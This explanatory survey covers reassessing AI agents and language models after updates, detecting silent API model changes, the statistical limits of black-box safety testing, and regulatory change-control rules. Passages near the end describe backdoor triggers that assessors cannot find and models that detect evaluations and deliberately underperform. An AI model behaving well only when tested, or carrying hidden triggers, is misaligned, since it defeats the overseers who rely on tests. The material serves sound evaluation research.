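*Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) presents DAAISy, an algorithm for reassessing a system after it has changed. In the paper's example, a rover can, according to its old description, collect rock samples when it is at the right place, has its analysis equipment and has at least half its battery charge. After an update, it needs a full battery. Mission planners who don't know this would keep sending it out half charged and get too few samples.

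The algorithm needs the old description, a short log of what the updated rover has done, and a simulator in which to question it. It then works in four steps:

1. Compare the log with the old description. For each instruction in the log, check whether the facts before and after it fit what the description predicts.
2. Mark the slots in the description that may have changed. Treat these as unknown and leave the others as they were.
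3. Question the rover about the marked slots only. To find out whether collecting a sample requires a full battery, take a situation from the log in which the rover collected one, change only the battery, and give the instruction again.
4. Discard every candidate description that predicts something other than what the rover did, and continue until no marked slot is left.

The algorithm can fill some slots from the log without asking a question. If the log shows the rover collecting one sample with its camera on and another with its camera off, then collecting a sample doesn't depend on whether the camera is on. If an instruction doesn't appear in the log, the algorithm uses a planner to find questions, as the Agent Interrogation Algorithm does.

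DAAISy makes the same assumptions as the Agent Interrogation Algorithm and also assumes that the vocabulary stays the same. If these assumptions hold, it finds the correct entry for every slot it marks, so its only possible error is failing to mark a slot.

### Why a lost ability leaves no trace

If the opposite update lets the rover collect a sample with half a battery instead of a full one, the log will sooner or later record a sample collected with half a battery. This is impossible under the old description, so one such entry is enough to mark the slot.

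The real update removed an ability. The log now shows the rover collecting samples with a full battery, which the old description also allows. It never shows the rover collecting a sample with half a battery, but the rover may never have needed to. Successful actions show what a system can do, but they can't rule out a description that credits it with more abilities than it has.

DAAISy looks for lost abilities by comparing plans. Suppose the rover is next to a rock and a charger with half a battery, and has to take a sample and finish fully charged. Under the old description, the shortest plan is to collect and then recharge. The updated rover recharges, collects and recharges again. If the rover always takes the shortest plan available, the extra step means that it can no longer do something it used to do. The algorithm makes this comparison for every stretch of the log. Where the old plan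 is shorter, it compares the two plans step by step and marks the old plan's instruction at the first point where they differ, in this case "collect".

The comparison works only if the assessor can make the system plan optimally, because a detour caused by poor planning looks just like a lost ability. This is a serious restriction, since practical planners rarely plan optimally and a neural network that picks one action at a time may have no optimal planning mode.

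The rule for choosing which instruction to mark can also fail. Suppose the rock is some distance from the charger, where the rover starts and ends its trip, and driving uses no charge. The old plan was to drive out, collect, drive back and recharge. The updated rover recharges before it leaves, so the plans differ at the first step and the algorithm marks "drive out", which hasn't changed. The rover may have delayed driving out only because a later step would no longer work, a possibility Nayyar and colleagues overlook when they reason that the first instruction to differ must itself have changed. The assessor then wastes a few questions on the wrong instruction and misses the ability the rover has actually lost, unless another part of the log reveals it. An assessor could instead mark all the remaining instructions in the old plan, but this would require more questions.

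### How much the method saves and misses

Nayyar and colleagues tested DAAISy on six planning problems from international competitions. The competition version served as the updated system, and they made the "old" descriptions by randomly altering the true one. DAAISy got a single ten-step log from an optimal planner. The table shows the average number of questions when half the slots had changed. The last column gives the number of questions that the Agent Interrogation Algorithm, starting from nothing, needed to match DAAISy's accuracy, though it needs more to finish.

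| Problem | DAAISy | From scratch, to equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 6.5 | 15 |
| Miconic (lifts) | 7.7 | 32 |
| Satellite | 9 | 34 |
| Blocksworld | 11.4 | 40 |
| Termes (building robots) | 27 | 115 |
| Rovers | 61 | 316 |

DAAISy reduced the number of questions least for Gripper, the simplest problem, and most for Rovers, where it needed about a fifth as many. The number of questions grew with the amount of change, so a small update took few questions to assess.

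The accuracy results are less reassuring. For Gripper and Blocksworld, the new description was almost entirely correct when at most 40 per cent of the slots had changed. When more than half had changed, at least 70 per cent of the slots were correct in five of the six problems. When every slot had changed, at least half were correct in all six. The Agent Interrogation Algorithm always produced a completely correct description because it queries every slot.

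A description that is 70 per cent correct is not safe to give to a nurse, especially as nothing in it shows which statements are out of date. The hospital should therefore record which slots it has checked since the update and which it has carried over without checking. Otherwise a missed change will carry into the next reassessment, which starts from the faulty description.

A longer log would help, because a hospital robot probably takes more than ten steps in one delivery. Nayyar and colleagues show that some finite set of observations would make the result completely correct, but an assessor can't tell whether the log already contains it. They also don't establish how much a system must change before it is better to start from scratch. Real updates may behave differently from the random ones they used, because a manufacturer who changes the gripper software will probably alter many slots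 of a few instructions.

### Learning about the change from people

DAAISy gets its answers from the updated system, whereas Marshal, the program described in *Maintaining Evolving Domain Models* (Bryce, Benton and Boldt, 2016), gets them from a person. Marshal keeps a planning tool's description of its domain in line with what the tool's expert users know. In one example, from the International Space Station, a leak check closes the valves of a nitrogen tank, so nobody can use the nitrogen until the check is over. The flight controllers knew this, but the planning tool had no such rule. The planners kept leak checks and nitrogen use apart until one plan overlapped them and failed.

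Marshal keeps many candidate descriptions, between 128 and 1,024 in the tests. When the user labels a plan as valid or invalid, Marshal alters the candidates slightly, because the correct description may have changed, and gives more weight to those that match the label. It then picks the question whose answer would reveal most about whether the latest plan works, such as whether the leak check must be over before nitrogen is used. A candidate that conflicts with the user's answer becomes unlikely but stays possible, so one wrong answer doesn't ruin the result.

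The user in the tests was a program whose knowledge changed six times, with 108 plans after each change. On four planning problems, the versions of Marshal that allowed for change generally made smaller errors than the version that did not. The version that did not allow for change also did not use the plans, so part of the difference may have come from having less information. Answering up to three questions per plan either reduced the errors or did not increase them.

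Marshal does not need a simulator or a system that plans optimally, and a user can report a loss by rejecting a plan. But it learns only what the user believes. After an unannounced update to the robot, a nurse would answer from experience with the old version. Marshal is therefore better suited to changes that people know about, such as a new ward rule or a closed corridor, and DAAISy to changes inside the robot.

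### Noticing that a rented model has changed

Both methods are useful only if somebody suspects a change. A hospital may have no reason to suspect one if it rents the language model that reads its nurses' orders. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documents and interfaces of nine model providers. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one in the published safety tests. Ten documented releases in nineteen months used the same name, "deepseek-chat". Six of the nine providers also had terms of use that forbid or may discourage independent testing.

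Several recent methods detect such changes from outside. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes the cheapest. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and some providers report the highest of these. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and compares the average probabilities with earlier ones. It needs a statistical test because the probabilities fluctuate even when the model has not changed. On small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

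The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about changes they had suspected earlier, two said they could not share details and two didn't reply. The method also works only on services that report probabilities, which were just 23 per cent of those the researchers could contact through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models.

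*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text of its answers. The method looks for prompts on which the top two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely. On these prompts, even a model set to always choose the most likely token sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and it then gives the same answer every time.

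The test sends five such prompts three times each. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives three identical answers to one prompt a quarter of the time, so identical answers to a single prompt are weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would do this by chance only about once in a thousand checks (0.25⁵). In tests on nine open models, a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one about 90 per cent of the time, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method managed 61 per cent at the same cost. On 53 commercial services, the test found eight lasting changes in 23 days, one of which the provider confirmed in its public change log. A search of 131 services found suitable prompts for only 78 per cent of them, so some services can't be monitored this way.

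A more expensive method sends 800 short requests per check and compares the meaning of the answers. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested it by changing a model on their own server in five ways, as described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. The method detected four of the changes at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect the fifth, a slight reduction in the randomness of the answers.

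None of these methods can identify what changed or whether it matters. In one case, Leshin and colleagues flagged a commercial service that turned out to have moved to different hardware after a breakdown. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with providers that send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. If that fraction is a tenth, there is about a one-in-five chance that none of 15 test requests reaches the cheaper model. The first Chauvin team therefore recommends using its method as a cheap alarm that prompts a fuller investigation.

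### Which tests to repeat

DAAISy's investigation after an alarm is clear because a planning robot's description consists of separate slots. A language model has no such description. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) points out that an assessor can't tell from a change to an agent built on a language model which test questions the change affects. The assessor can still save time by repeating only some of the tests.

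She and Lin studied an agent at Meta that answers questions about data. Its developers kept changing it, and a full test of 519 questions took about three hours. She and Lin used records of 574 test runs to compare ways of estimating the full score from fewer questions. With 200 questions, the best method, which chose each question based on the answers so far, was off by 1.03 percentage points on average. A fixed set of 200 questions covering the whole range of difficulty was off by 1.4 points, and 200 random questions by 1.79.

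They also tried something close to differential assessment. If a question had nearly always had the same verdict in the past week, they reused that verdict, and they asked the agent only the remaining questions. This was less accurate than random sampling. Even when the agent answered 69 per cent of the questions, the error was 1.54 points, compared with 0.93 when it answered a random 67 per cent. Old verdicts seem to become unreliable even after looking stable for days, and the same may be true of the slots that DAAISy leaves unmarked.

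A system's overall score can rise after a change even though it gets worse at some kinds of task. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) divided the test tasks of a software-repair agent into 52 groups of similar tasks. When Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the agent, the share of tasks it solved rose from 71.4 to 76.8 per cent, but its results got worse in seven groups. A switch between two other models, from different families, raised the share from 56.4 to 63.4 per cent, but results got worse in 13 groups. Some of these declines may be due to chance, because the smallest groups had only five tasks and one extra failure was enough to count as a decline.

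Muse and colleagues then tried to predict which groups had got worse by running a few tasks from each on the new version. With four tasks per group, about 40 per cent of the whole test, the best ranking scored roughly 0.6 on a scale where a random order gets about 0.5. With one or two tasks per group, even the best ranking for the two Claude models was no better than random. Assessors can therefore estimate a language model's overall score from a few tasks, but they can't yet reliably tell which groups have got worse without running most of the test.

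A simpler comparison counts how often the old and new versions treat the same request differently. *RADE* (2026) suggests recording only the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. If the new version refuses orders that the old one carried out, the count shows it. But if the nurse orders a delivery to room 12 and the new version authorises one to room 21, the type of outcome is the same and the count misses the error. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the content as well.

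### Choosing between a spot check, a differential and a full reassessment

A spot check runs a small, fixed set of tests to see whether anything has changed. This is enough for routine monitoring, but an alarm or an announced update calls for more. Abraham and Bucknall propose a full re-evaluation when an update shifts a system's abilities or refusals beyond a set threshold, and only updated documentation when its answers merely drift. Their thresholds are illustrative and untested. Some of the rules below also have more evidence behind them than others.

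| Situation | What to do | Basis for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier can change the model without notice | Run an automatic change detector every day or every hour | Evidence: experiments on altered models and monitoring of commercial services |
| The detector raises an alarm, or the supplier announces a new version of a language model | Repeat a set of tests that covers the whole range, and don't reuse old verdicts | Evidence: records of one company's agent, which measured overall scores but not missed faults |
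| A planning robot has had a small update, and the hospital has a correct old description and a simulator | Use differential assessment | Evidence: simulated planning problems with random changes |
| Much of the behaviour has probably changed | Start from scratch | Partly evidence: DAAISy became less accurate as more changed, but nobody has established a threshold |
| The update brings new facts that the old vocabulary can't express | Extend the vocabulary and start from scratch | Reasoning: DAAISy assumes an unchanged vocabulary |
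| Losing a particular ability could injure someone | Question the system about that ability after every update, whatever the log shows | Reasoning: a log of successful actions may not reveal a loss |
| Nothing seems to have changed for a long time | Repeat the full assessment at fixed intervals | Judgement: She and Lin recommend it, but have not tested how often it is necessary |

Following the rule about dangerous losses need not take many runs. In the example of the robot at the door, five runs were enough to determine the whole description of one instruction. After every update, a hospital could do five such runs for each of the few instructions that matter most, such as opening a fire door or putting down a tray, and use differential assessment for the rest.

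## Judging how much black-box testing can establish

Five runs can establish how a robot opens a door only if the robot does the same thing every time. If its behaviour varies by chance, the assessor has to count failures, and the number of runs limits what the assessor can conclude, even if none of them fail.

### What a clean record supports

If the robot's true failure rate is p and deliveries are independent, the chance of n deliveries without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 per cent and 300 deliveries, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A robot that fails at least 1 per cent of the time would therefore complete 300 deliveries without a failure less than one time in twenty, so statisticians say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. In general, n deliveries without a failure show with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, an approximation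 called the rule of three.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this kind of confidence measures how likely a bad system would have been to fail the test. It is not a 95 per cent probability that the system is good enough. To calculate that probability, the assessor would also have to state how likely it seemed, before the test, that the system was good enough.

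A limit of 1 per cent may be too weak. In a hospital with 200 deliveries a day, it allows two failures a day. To support a claim of less than one failure a year on average, the robot would need three years of deliveries without a failure. A single failure during testing raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per cent for 300 runs.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of language models. If a model responds harmlessly to all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, the result supports a claim that its harm rate is below 0.57 per cent. A model with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would still get a clean result 59 per cent of the time. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight test sets Kaur examined contains. Comparing versions takes even more,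 since an assessor needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that an update has halved a harm rate of 1 per cent.

All these numbers depend on the runs being independent, but test prompts often come in families. If an assessor writes ten prompts from each template and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's rough correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Three hundred runs then count as 158 independent runs, and the limit rises to 1.9 per cent. If an expert tries a hundred attacks and bases each on the response to the last, they count together as one trial.

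What the assessor counts also matters. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 said that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt, but the report doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Kaur points out that users receive responses, so they need to know the proportion of responses that are harmful.

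Salako and Muhammad (2026) write in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that independence is only ever approximate for a machine whose decisions follow one another. An assessor who doubts independence can allow for that doubt by setting a more cautious limit, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) does. A record with no failures also means little if nobody looked for them properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study searched for harm before relying on a count of zero.

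### Starting again after each update

The count applies to only one version. The table shows the best result each version can achieve before the next one replaces it, assuming the robot makes 100 deliveries a week and never fails.

| Time between updates | Clean deliveries per version | Failure rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5,200 | Below 0.06% |
| Four weeks | 400 | Below 0.75% |
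| One week | 100 | Below 3% |
| One day | About 14 | Below 19% |

Each update resets the count to zero. With daily updates, the hospital could run for ten years without a failure and still be unable to justify a figure better than 19 per cent for the version in use.

A year of failure-free deliveries by thirteen versions puts their average failure rate below 0.06 per cent. But the newest version, which is the one carrying the medicine, could have a rate of nearly 0.75 per cent if the other twelve had a rate of zero. Pooling the runs to judge the newest version requires assuming that its failure rate is no higher than that of the others. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes data from earlier versions as probably unusable for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain what the models do.

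Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a separate, unchanging safety system catches most of the dangerous errors, it may keep the overall failure rate low and roughly constant while the learned part changes. They call this a first approximation because a new version may make different errors, which the safety system may not catch as well.

The other defence is confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how little this supports by itself. With probability c, the new version's failure rate is at most the old rate p. Otherwise it could be anything up to 1. The expected rate is therefore at most

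c × p + (1 − c).

If the old version failed once in 1,000 runs and the assessor is 95 per cent confident that the new one is at least as reliable, the chance that the new version fails on a given run is at most 5.1 per cent. Even complete confidence would only bring this down to the old rate of 0.1 per cent. Most of the 5.1 per cent comes from the possibility that the new version always fails. A few test runs would rule that out, so the old evidence is much more useful when combined with new runs.

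How much the earlier evidence helps depends on the assessor's other beliefs. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the example of a driverless car that has driven in winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, and was 80 per cent confident before any driving that the car fails at most once in 10,000 scenarios in either season. As evidence that the car's failure rate in summer is below one in 1,000, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 failure-free summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less. The car's software stays the same in this example, and the researchers leave updates to future work, so the hospital can't apply the same ratio to a new version of its robot.

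### One set of tests for several environments

A hospital with many wards would like to avoid testing the robot separately in each. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, shows when this is possible. It treats an environment as a mix of situations and studies how many tests are needed to estimate the average failure rate well in every environment at once.

For example, the robot meets a closed fire door on 10 per cent of deliveries in ward A and 50 per cent in ward B. The assessor includes a closed door in 30 per cent of the tests. The robot fails 2 per cent of those tests and none of the others, so its overall failure rate in the tests is 0.6 per cent. To get the rate for ward A, the assessor multiplies the weight of each closed-door test by 10/30, which gives 0.2 per cent. For ward B, the factor is 50/30, which gives 1 per cent.

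The price of sharing tests depends on how far each ward differs from the test mix. To measure this, square each situation's share in the ward, divide by its share in the tests, add the results and subtract 1. Both wards score 0.19. V is the highest score of any ward, for the test mix that makes this highest score as low as possible. For m wards, the number of tests needed is roughly proportional to

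(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²,

where ε is the error the assessor will accept and δ is the accepted chance that any of the estimates misses by more. Here 1 + V is only 1.19, so the second ward costs little. If the wards had no situations in common, 1 + V would equal the number of wards, and the hospital would save nothing by sharing tests.

Reweighting works only if the system stays the same throughout and the assessor knows how often each situation occurs in each ward. It can't help with a situation that the tests leave out, so if only ward C has a ramp, somebody has to test the robot on a ramp.

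### Rules with no exceptions

An average is not enough for a rule such as "never give a patient a medicine they are allergic to". The same paper proves that black-box tests can't in general certify such rules.

In a hypothetical case, 40 yes/no facts describe an order, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible orders. One robot never breaks the rule, while another breaks it for a block of 1,001 consecutive orders somewhere in the numbered list. If the assessor asks a million questions, the chance that any of them falls in the block is less than one in a thousand. If none does, both robots give the same answers, so any number of violations the assessor reports will be wrong by at least 500 for one of them.

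Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help, because those answers contain no hint of where the block is. Knowing that the robot's program is small doesn't help either, because the faulty robot only has to check whether the order's number lies between two limits, and a small program can do that. Wu and colleagues prove the result for circuits made of simple logical operations. They expect something similar for neural networks but haven't proved it.

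The rule of three still holds. If every order were equally likely, the faulty robot would break its rule about once in a billion orders, and few hospitals would worry. But one ward's orders might all fall in the bad block.

### Conditions that are rare in tests and common in use

A car maker might test a car on a collection of journeys that includes hardly any snow, and then sell it to someone who lives in the mountains. Vishal Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses this example for a general result about hidden conditions. (The author works at Johns Hopkins University and is not the Siddharth Srivastava who helped develop the questioning methods.)

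Compare a car that is safe in all weathers with one that crashes whenever it snows. Snow occurs in a share ε of the tests and a share δ of real journeys. The chance that m tests include no snow is (1 − ε)ᵐ, and in that case the two cars have identical records. Their real risks differ by δ × L, where L is the extra harm that snow causes. Any estimate of the risk is closer to one car's true value than to the other's, so it is wrong by at least half the difference if the assessor happens to have the other car. Without snow in the tests, this happens half the time. The average error is therefore at least

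(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

for one of the two cars. If snow occurs in one test in 1,000 but on every real journey, and L is 1, then 300 tests leave an average error of at least 18 percentage points. The rule of three would give "under 1 per cent" for the same 300 clean tests. That figure is correct for journeys like those in the tests, but it doesn't apply in the mountains. To have a 95 per cent chance of including snow even once, the maker would need 2,996 tests.

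This bound applies to an assessor who takes whatever the test collection provides. An assessor who suspects that snow matters can test in snow. For assessors who choose their questions, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound, which depends on how rare the condition is among possible questions rather than how common it is in use. If one in 1,000 possible questions involves the condition, the guaranteed error is at most 0.025 percentage points.

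The one exception is that someone could build a system with a hidden trigger. Anyone with the secret key could set it off every time, but no assessor with a realistic amount of computing power could find the key. The proof relies on standard but unproven assumptions from cryptography. It applies to deliberate sabotage, and Srivastava says the results don't imply that ordinary trained models have such triggers.

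Some trained models have triggers that could occur in ordinary use. For example, a request for Python formatting brought out misaligned answers in Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o model, and a software company might make such requests all day.

Kaur also argues that a clean result is no evidence of how a system will behave in use unless the assessor can justify a link between the test questions and the real ones. In a comparison with 9,089 real requests to chatbots, the prompts in two popular safety tests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. This shows that the tests differ from ordinary use, but they may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

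### Why questioning methods can still succeed

The methods that query a robot have been proved to produce descriptions that eventually match its true behaviour. These proofs don't contradict the limits above, because they start from different assumptions.

| | Questioning a planning robot | Certifying a rule by testing | Hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may affect the behaviour | Only facts in a known vocabulary | Any combination of inputs | Something the assessor doesn't know about |
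| Where a fault can hide | In a wrong entry that affects many situations | In a tiny block of inputs | In situations that are rare in tests |
| How tests relate to use | The simulator is faithful, and the robot behaves the same when tested | The assessor may try any input | The mix of situations differs |
| Conclusion | A correct description after finitely many questions | No certificate without a huge number of questions | Clean tests may say little about use |

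The most important difference is how far a fault spreads. The Agent Interrogation Algorithm assumes that each instruction's condition is a plain list of facts joined by "and". If a description says that a tray makes no difference, but the robot can't open doors while carrying one, the description is wrong in half of the situations where it predicts success, so the mistake is easy to find. A robot that opens every door except in one rare combination of 40 facts would be much harder to catch, but the assumption excludes this case because no plain list could describe it.

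Bramblett and colleagues dropped that assumption but had to assume instead that the assessor has seen every possible result in every situation. This would take an impractical number of observations, so the limits on certifying rules still apply.

A hidden condition breaks the other assumptions. If snow isn't in the vocabulary, or the simulator has no snow, the questioning can finish normally and still produce a description that is wrong in the mountains, where it snows.

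### Systems that recognise a test

A system that can tell a simulator from a hospital, or a test question from a real one, could behave well only while it is being tested. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points out that two systems with different intentions can then behave identically in every test but differently in use, so testing their behaviour can't tell them apart.

Earlier research cited by Kaur and Srivastava found that language models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, and that they can deliberately do worse when they detect it. Neither finding includes a figure for how often released models do this. An assessor therefore has reason to give less weight to a test that finds no problems, but can't reliably calculate how much less.

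Kaur's method does show how quickly the value of a clean result can fall. Suppose a team of testers gets harmful output from 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it gets none from a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were (0.1/0.9). This is strong evidence from one attempt. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to distinguish equally well between harm rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. Now suppose unsafe models recognise half of the attempts that would have drawn harmful output from them, and behave well. The team's success rate with unsafe models drops to 45 per cent, and a failed attempt reduces the odds only to about 0.6 of what they were (0.55/0.9).

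Testers can measure how often their tests catch a reference model they know to be unsafe. But if the model they are assessing is better at recognising tests than the reference model, a clean result will be weaker evidence of safety than they think. Running more of the same tests will not fix this, because a model that always recognises the test will pass 3,000 runs as easily as 300.

### Getting stronger conclusions

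The hospital can restrict the controller's tasks. If a separate program accepts only orders for 12 rooms and eight medicines, there are 96 kinds of order, and the assessor can test them all. It also helps to use systems in which any fault would affect many inputs. Wu and colleagues give the example of a program that reports whether an odd number of certain facts are true. If it uses the wrong set of facts, it gets exactly half of all inputs wrong, and a test of 20 random inputs would miss the mistake about one time in a million. Few useful controllers are that simple, but the example shows why knowing a system's structure can be more useful than running extra tests.

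Access to a system's internals can supply such knowledge. For a small controller, engineers can prove that a property holds for every input in a region. For larger models, Srivastava considers a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activity and reports whether the hidden condition is present. The number of samples needed then depends on the probe's accuracy, not on how rare the condition is. Suppose a probe is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the condition is present. By Srivastava's formula, estimating the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence would take about 62,000 samples from real use and the same number from tests. But if the hospital can see which real deliveries fail, it can estimate the risk equally well by counting failures in about 740 of them. A probe is therefore most useful where failures are hard to see or too dangerous to wait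 for.

Testing the robot where it will be used removes the gap between the mix of situations it meets in testing and the mix it meets in real use. It can start with empty trays and a nurse walking beside it. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for aircraft. About 1,000 test flights can't support a claim about the hundreds of millions that a successful aircraft type will make, but they may support one about a small fleet's first six months. Those six months then support a claim about the next six, but only while the software stays the same.

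Logs have to record the type of each failure, such as a needless stop or a missed obstacle. Salako and Muhammad show that without this information, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. If a safety monitor brakes and no accident follows, somebody also has to reconstruct whether there would have been one without the monitor.

Enforced limits reduce what testing has to establish. The medicine drawer described earlier unlocks only for the right patient's wristband. Suppose 300 clean runs support a rate below 1 per cent for the robot taking medicine to the wrong patient, and 3,000 clean trials support a rate below 0.1 per cent for the lock opening when it shouldn't. If the two faults are independent, the wrong patient gets the medicine less than once in 100,000 deliveries, with at least 90 per cent confidence that both rates are below those figures.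 Testing the whole system directly would take about 300,000 clean deliveries. After an update to the robot, the hospital has to repeat only the 300 runs, as long as the lock hasn't changed. The calculation fails if one mistake can cause both faults, such as when the robot and the lock read the same wrong patient record.

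## Approving changes after release and deciding who answers for them

When a manufacturer updates a hospital's delivery robot, the robot's approval certificate no longer describes the version in use. The hospital can test the new version, but somebody has to decide whether it may carry medicine until testing is finished, and somebody has to be responsible if the wrong patient gets the medicine.

Approval lets people rely on a machine they can't examine. Patients don't read the robot's safety case, so they trust that someone competent has checked the robot, that the manufacturer would face consequences if it were unsafe, and that staff would notice if it started to fail. After an update, they can rely on that check only if the approval covered the change or someone has checked the change since.

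### Freeze, approve in advance or assess again

The strictest rule allows no changes after release. The version in use is then always the approved one, and its record of clean deliveries keeps growing instead of starting again at zero. But known faults, including security holes, stay unfixed. Freezing the software may also not freeze the behaviour, since a frozen planner still computes a new controller for every order, and an agent with a frozen model can still change through its own notes.

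A regulator can instead approve a class of changes in advance. It examines the method for making and testing them, and the manufacturer may then release any update that stays within the agreed limits and passes the agreed tests. This works for changes that somebody can describe beforehand.

The third option is to assess the system again after each significant change or at fixed intervals. This can cover changes that nobody foresaw, but an assessment that takes three months can't keep up with monthly updates. The reassessment also has to cover risks that involve more than one specialist field. Kapusta and colleagues describe a safety board that approves a robot's mechanical parts and a security team that checks its software for familiar weaknesses. Neither considers that someone could make the robot move dangerously by altering what its camera sees.

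A hospital will probably need all three. It could freeze the program that limits the robot's speed, approve in advance a procedure for retraining the camera when a new ward opens, and require a new assessment before the robot starts lifting patients.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed advance approval furthest. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again for each one. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) notes that this may be especially useful for AI devices designed to change over time. The final guidance of December 2024 widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025).

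The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. It covers all three main routes to market: those for devices similar to one already on sale, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and for the highest-risk devices.

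Suppose a company sells software that marks suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and wants to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. Its plan might contain the following:

- **The changes.** The company may retrain the software on images from two more brands of scanner. The software's purpose and the patients it serves stay the same.
- **The method.** The plan fixes where the new images come from, who labels them, how the company retrains the network, and how it informs hospitals. The new version must find at least 90 per cent of collapsed lungs in a set of images that the company has kept out of training, and must do so for each brand separately.
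- **The impact.** Retraining should help with the new scanners but could make the software worse with the old ones. The separate pass marks for each brand address this risk.

The plan lets the company release a retrained version only if it passes. Software that also looked for tumours would have a new purpose, so it would need a new application.

Passing the test means much less if the company can keep testing new versions until one passes. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the company trains 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires a final test on images not used in earlier tests. It should also compare each version with a fixed standard, so that small losses can't add up from one version to the next.

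An early example is Caption Guidance, software that coaches users through taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and, in its January 2021 action plan for AI software, highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. A change control plan suits this software because it has one narrow task, and specialists can judge whether the images are good enough for a diagnosis.

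The hospital robot is a harder case because its manufacturer could write a plan for retraining the camera, but not for every errand a nurse might invent. For tasks that nobody can list, a plan can only set the limits the robot must always obey and the checks it must pass before each new kind of task.

The argument for change plans rests mainly on logic and convenience, since patients get improvements sooner and the regulator has seen the tests in advance. Stronger evidence would come from comparing faults in devices updated under a plan with faults in similar devices that the FDA reviewed again after each change. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether the plans catch as many bad updates as a fresh review would.

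### European rules on modified AI systems

Most of the requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that makes hiring decisions or controls the safety functions of certain regulated products. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to such a system must have it assessed again. A change is substantial if it was not planned for in the original assessment and affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A change to the purpose for which the system was assessed is also substantial.

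For systems that keep learning after release, the Act has its own form of advance approval. Changes don't count as substantial if the manufacturer determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles an FDA plan, except that manufacturers of many high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, so no outsider has to agree that the planned changes are acceptable.

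The Act became law in August 2024, but its parts take effect at different times. Most of its rules for high-risk AI were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. A hospital should therefore check which date applies to its system before relying on these rules.

Separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the language model that reads a nurse's orders, began to apply in August 2025. Many companies fine-tune these models. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025, such a company becomes a provider itself only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the fine-tuning would have to take more than 10²⁴. A company that becomes a provider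 in this way has duties only for its modification.

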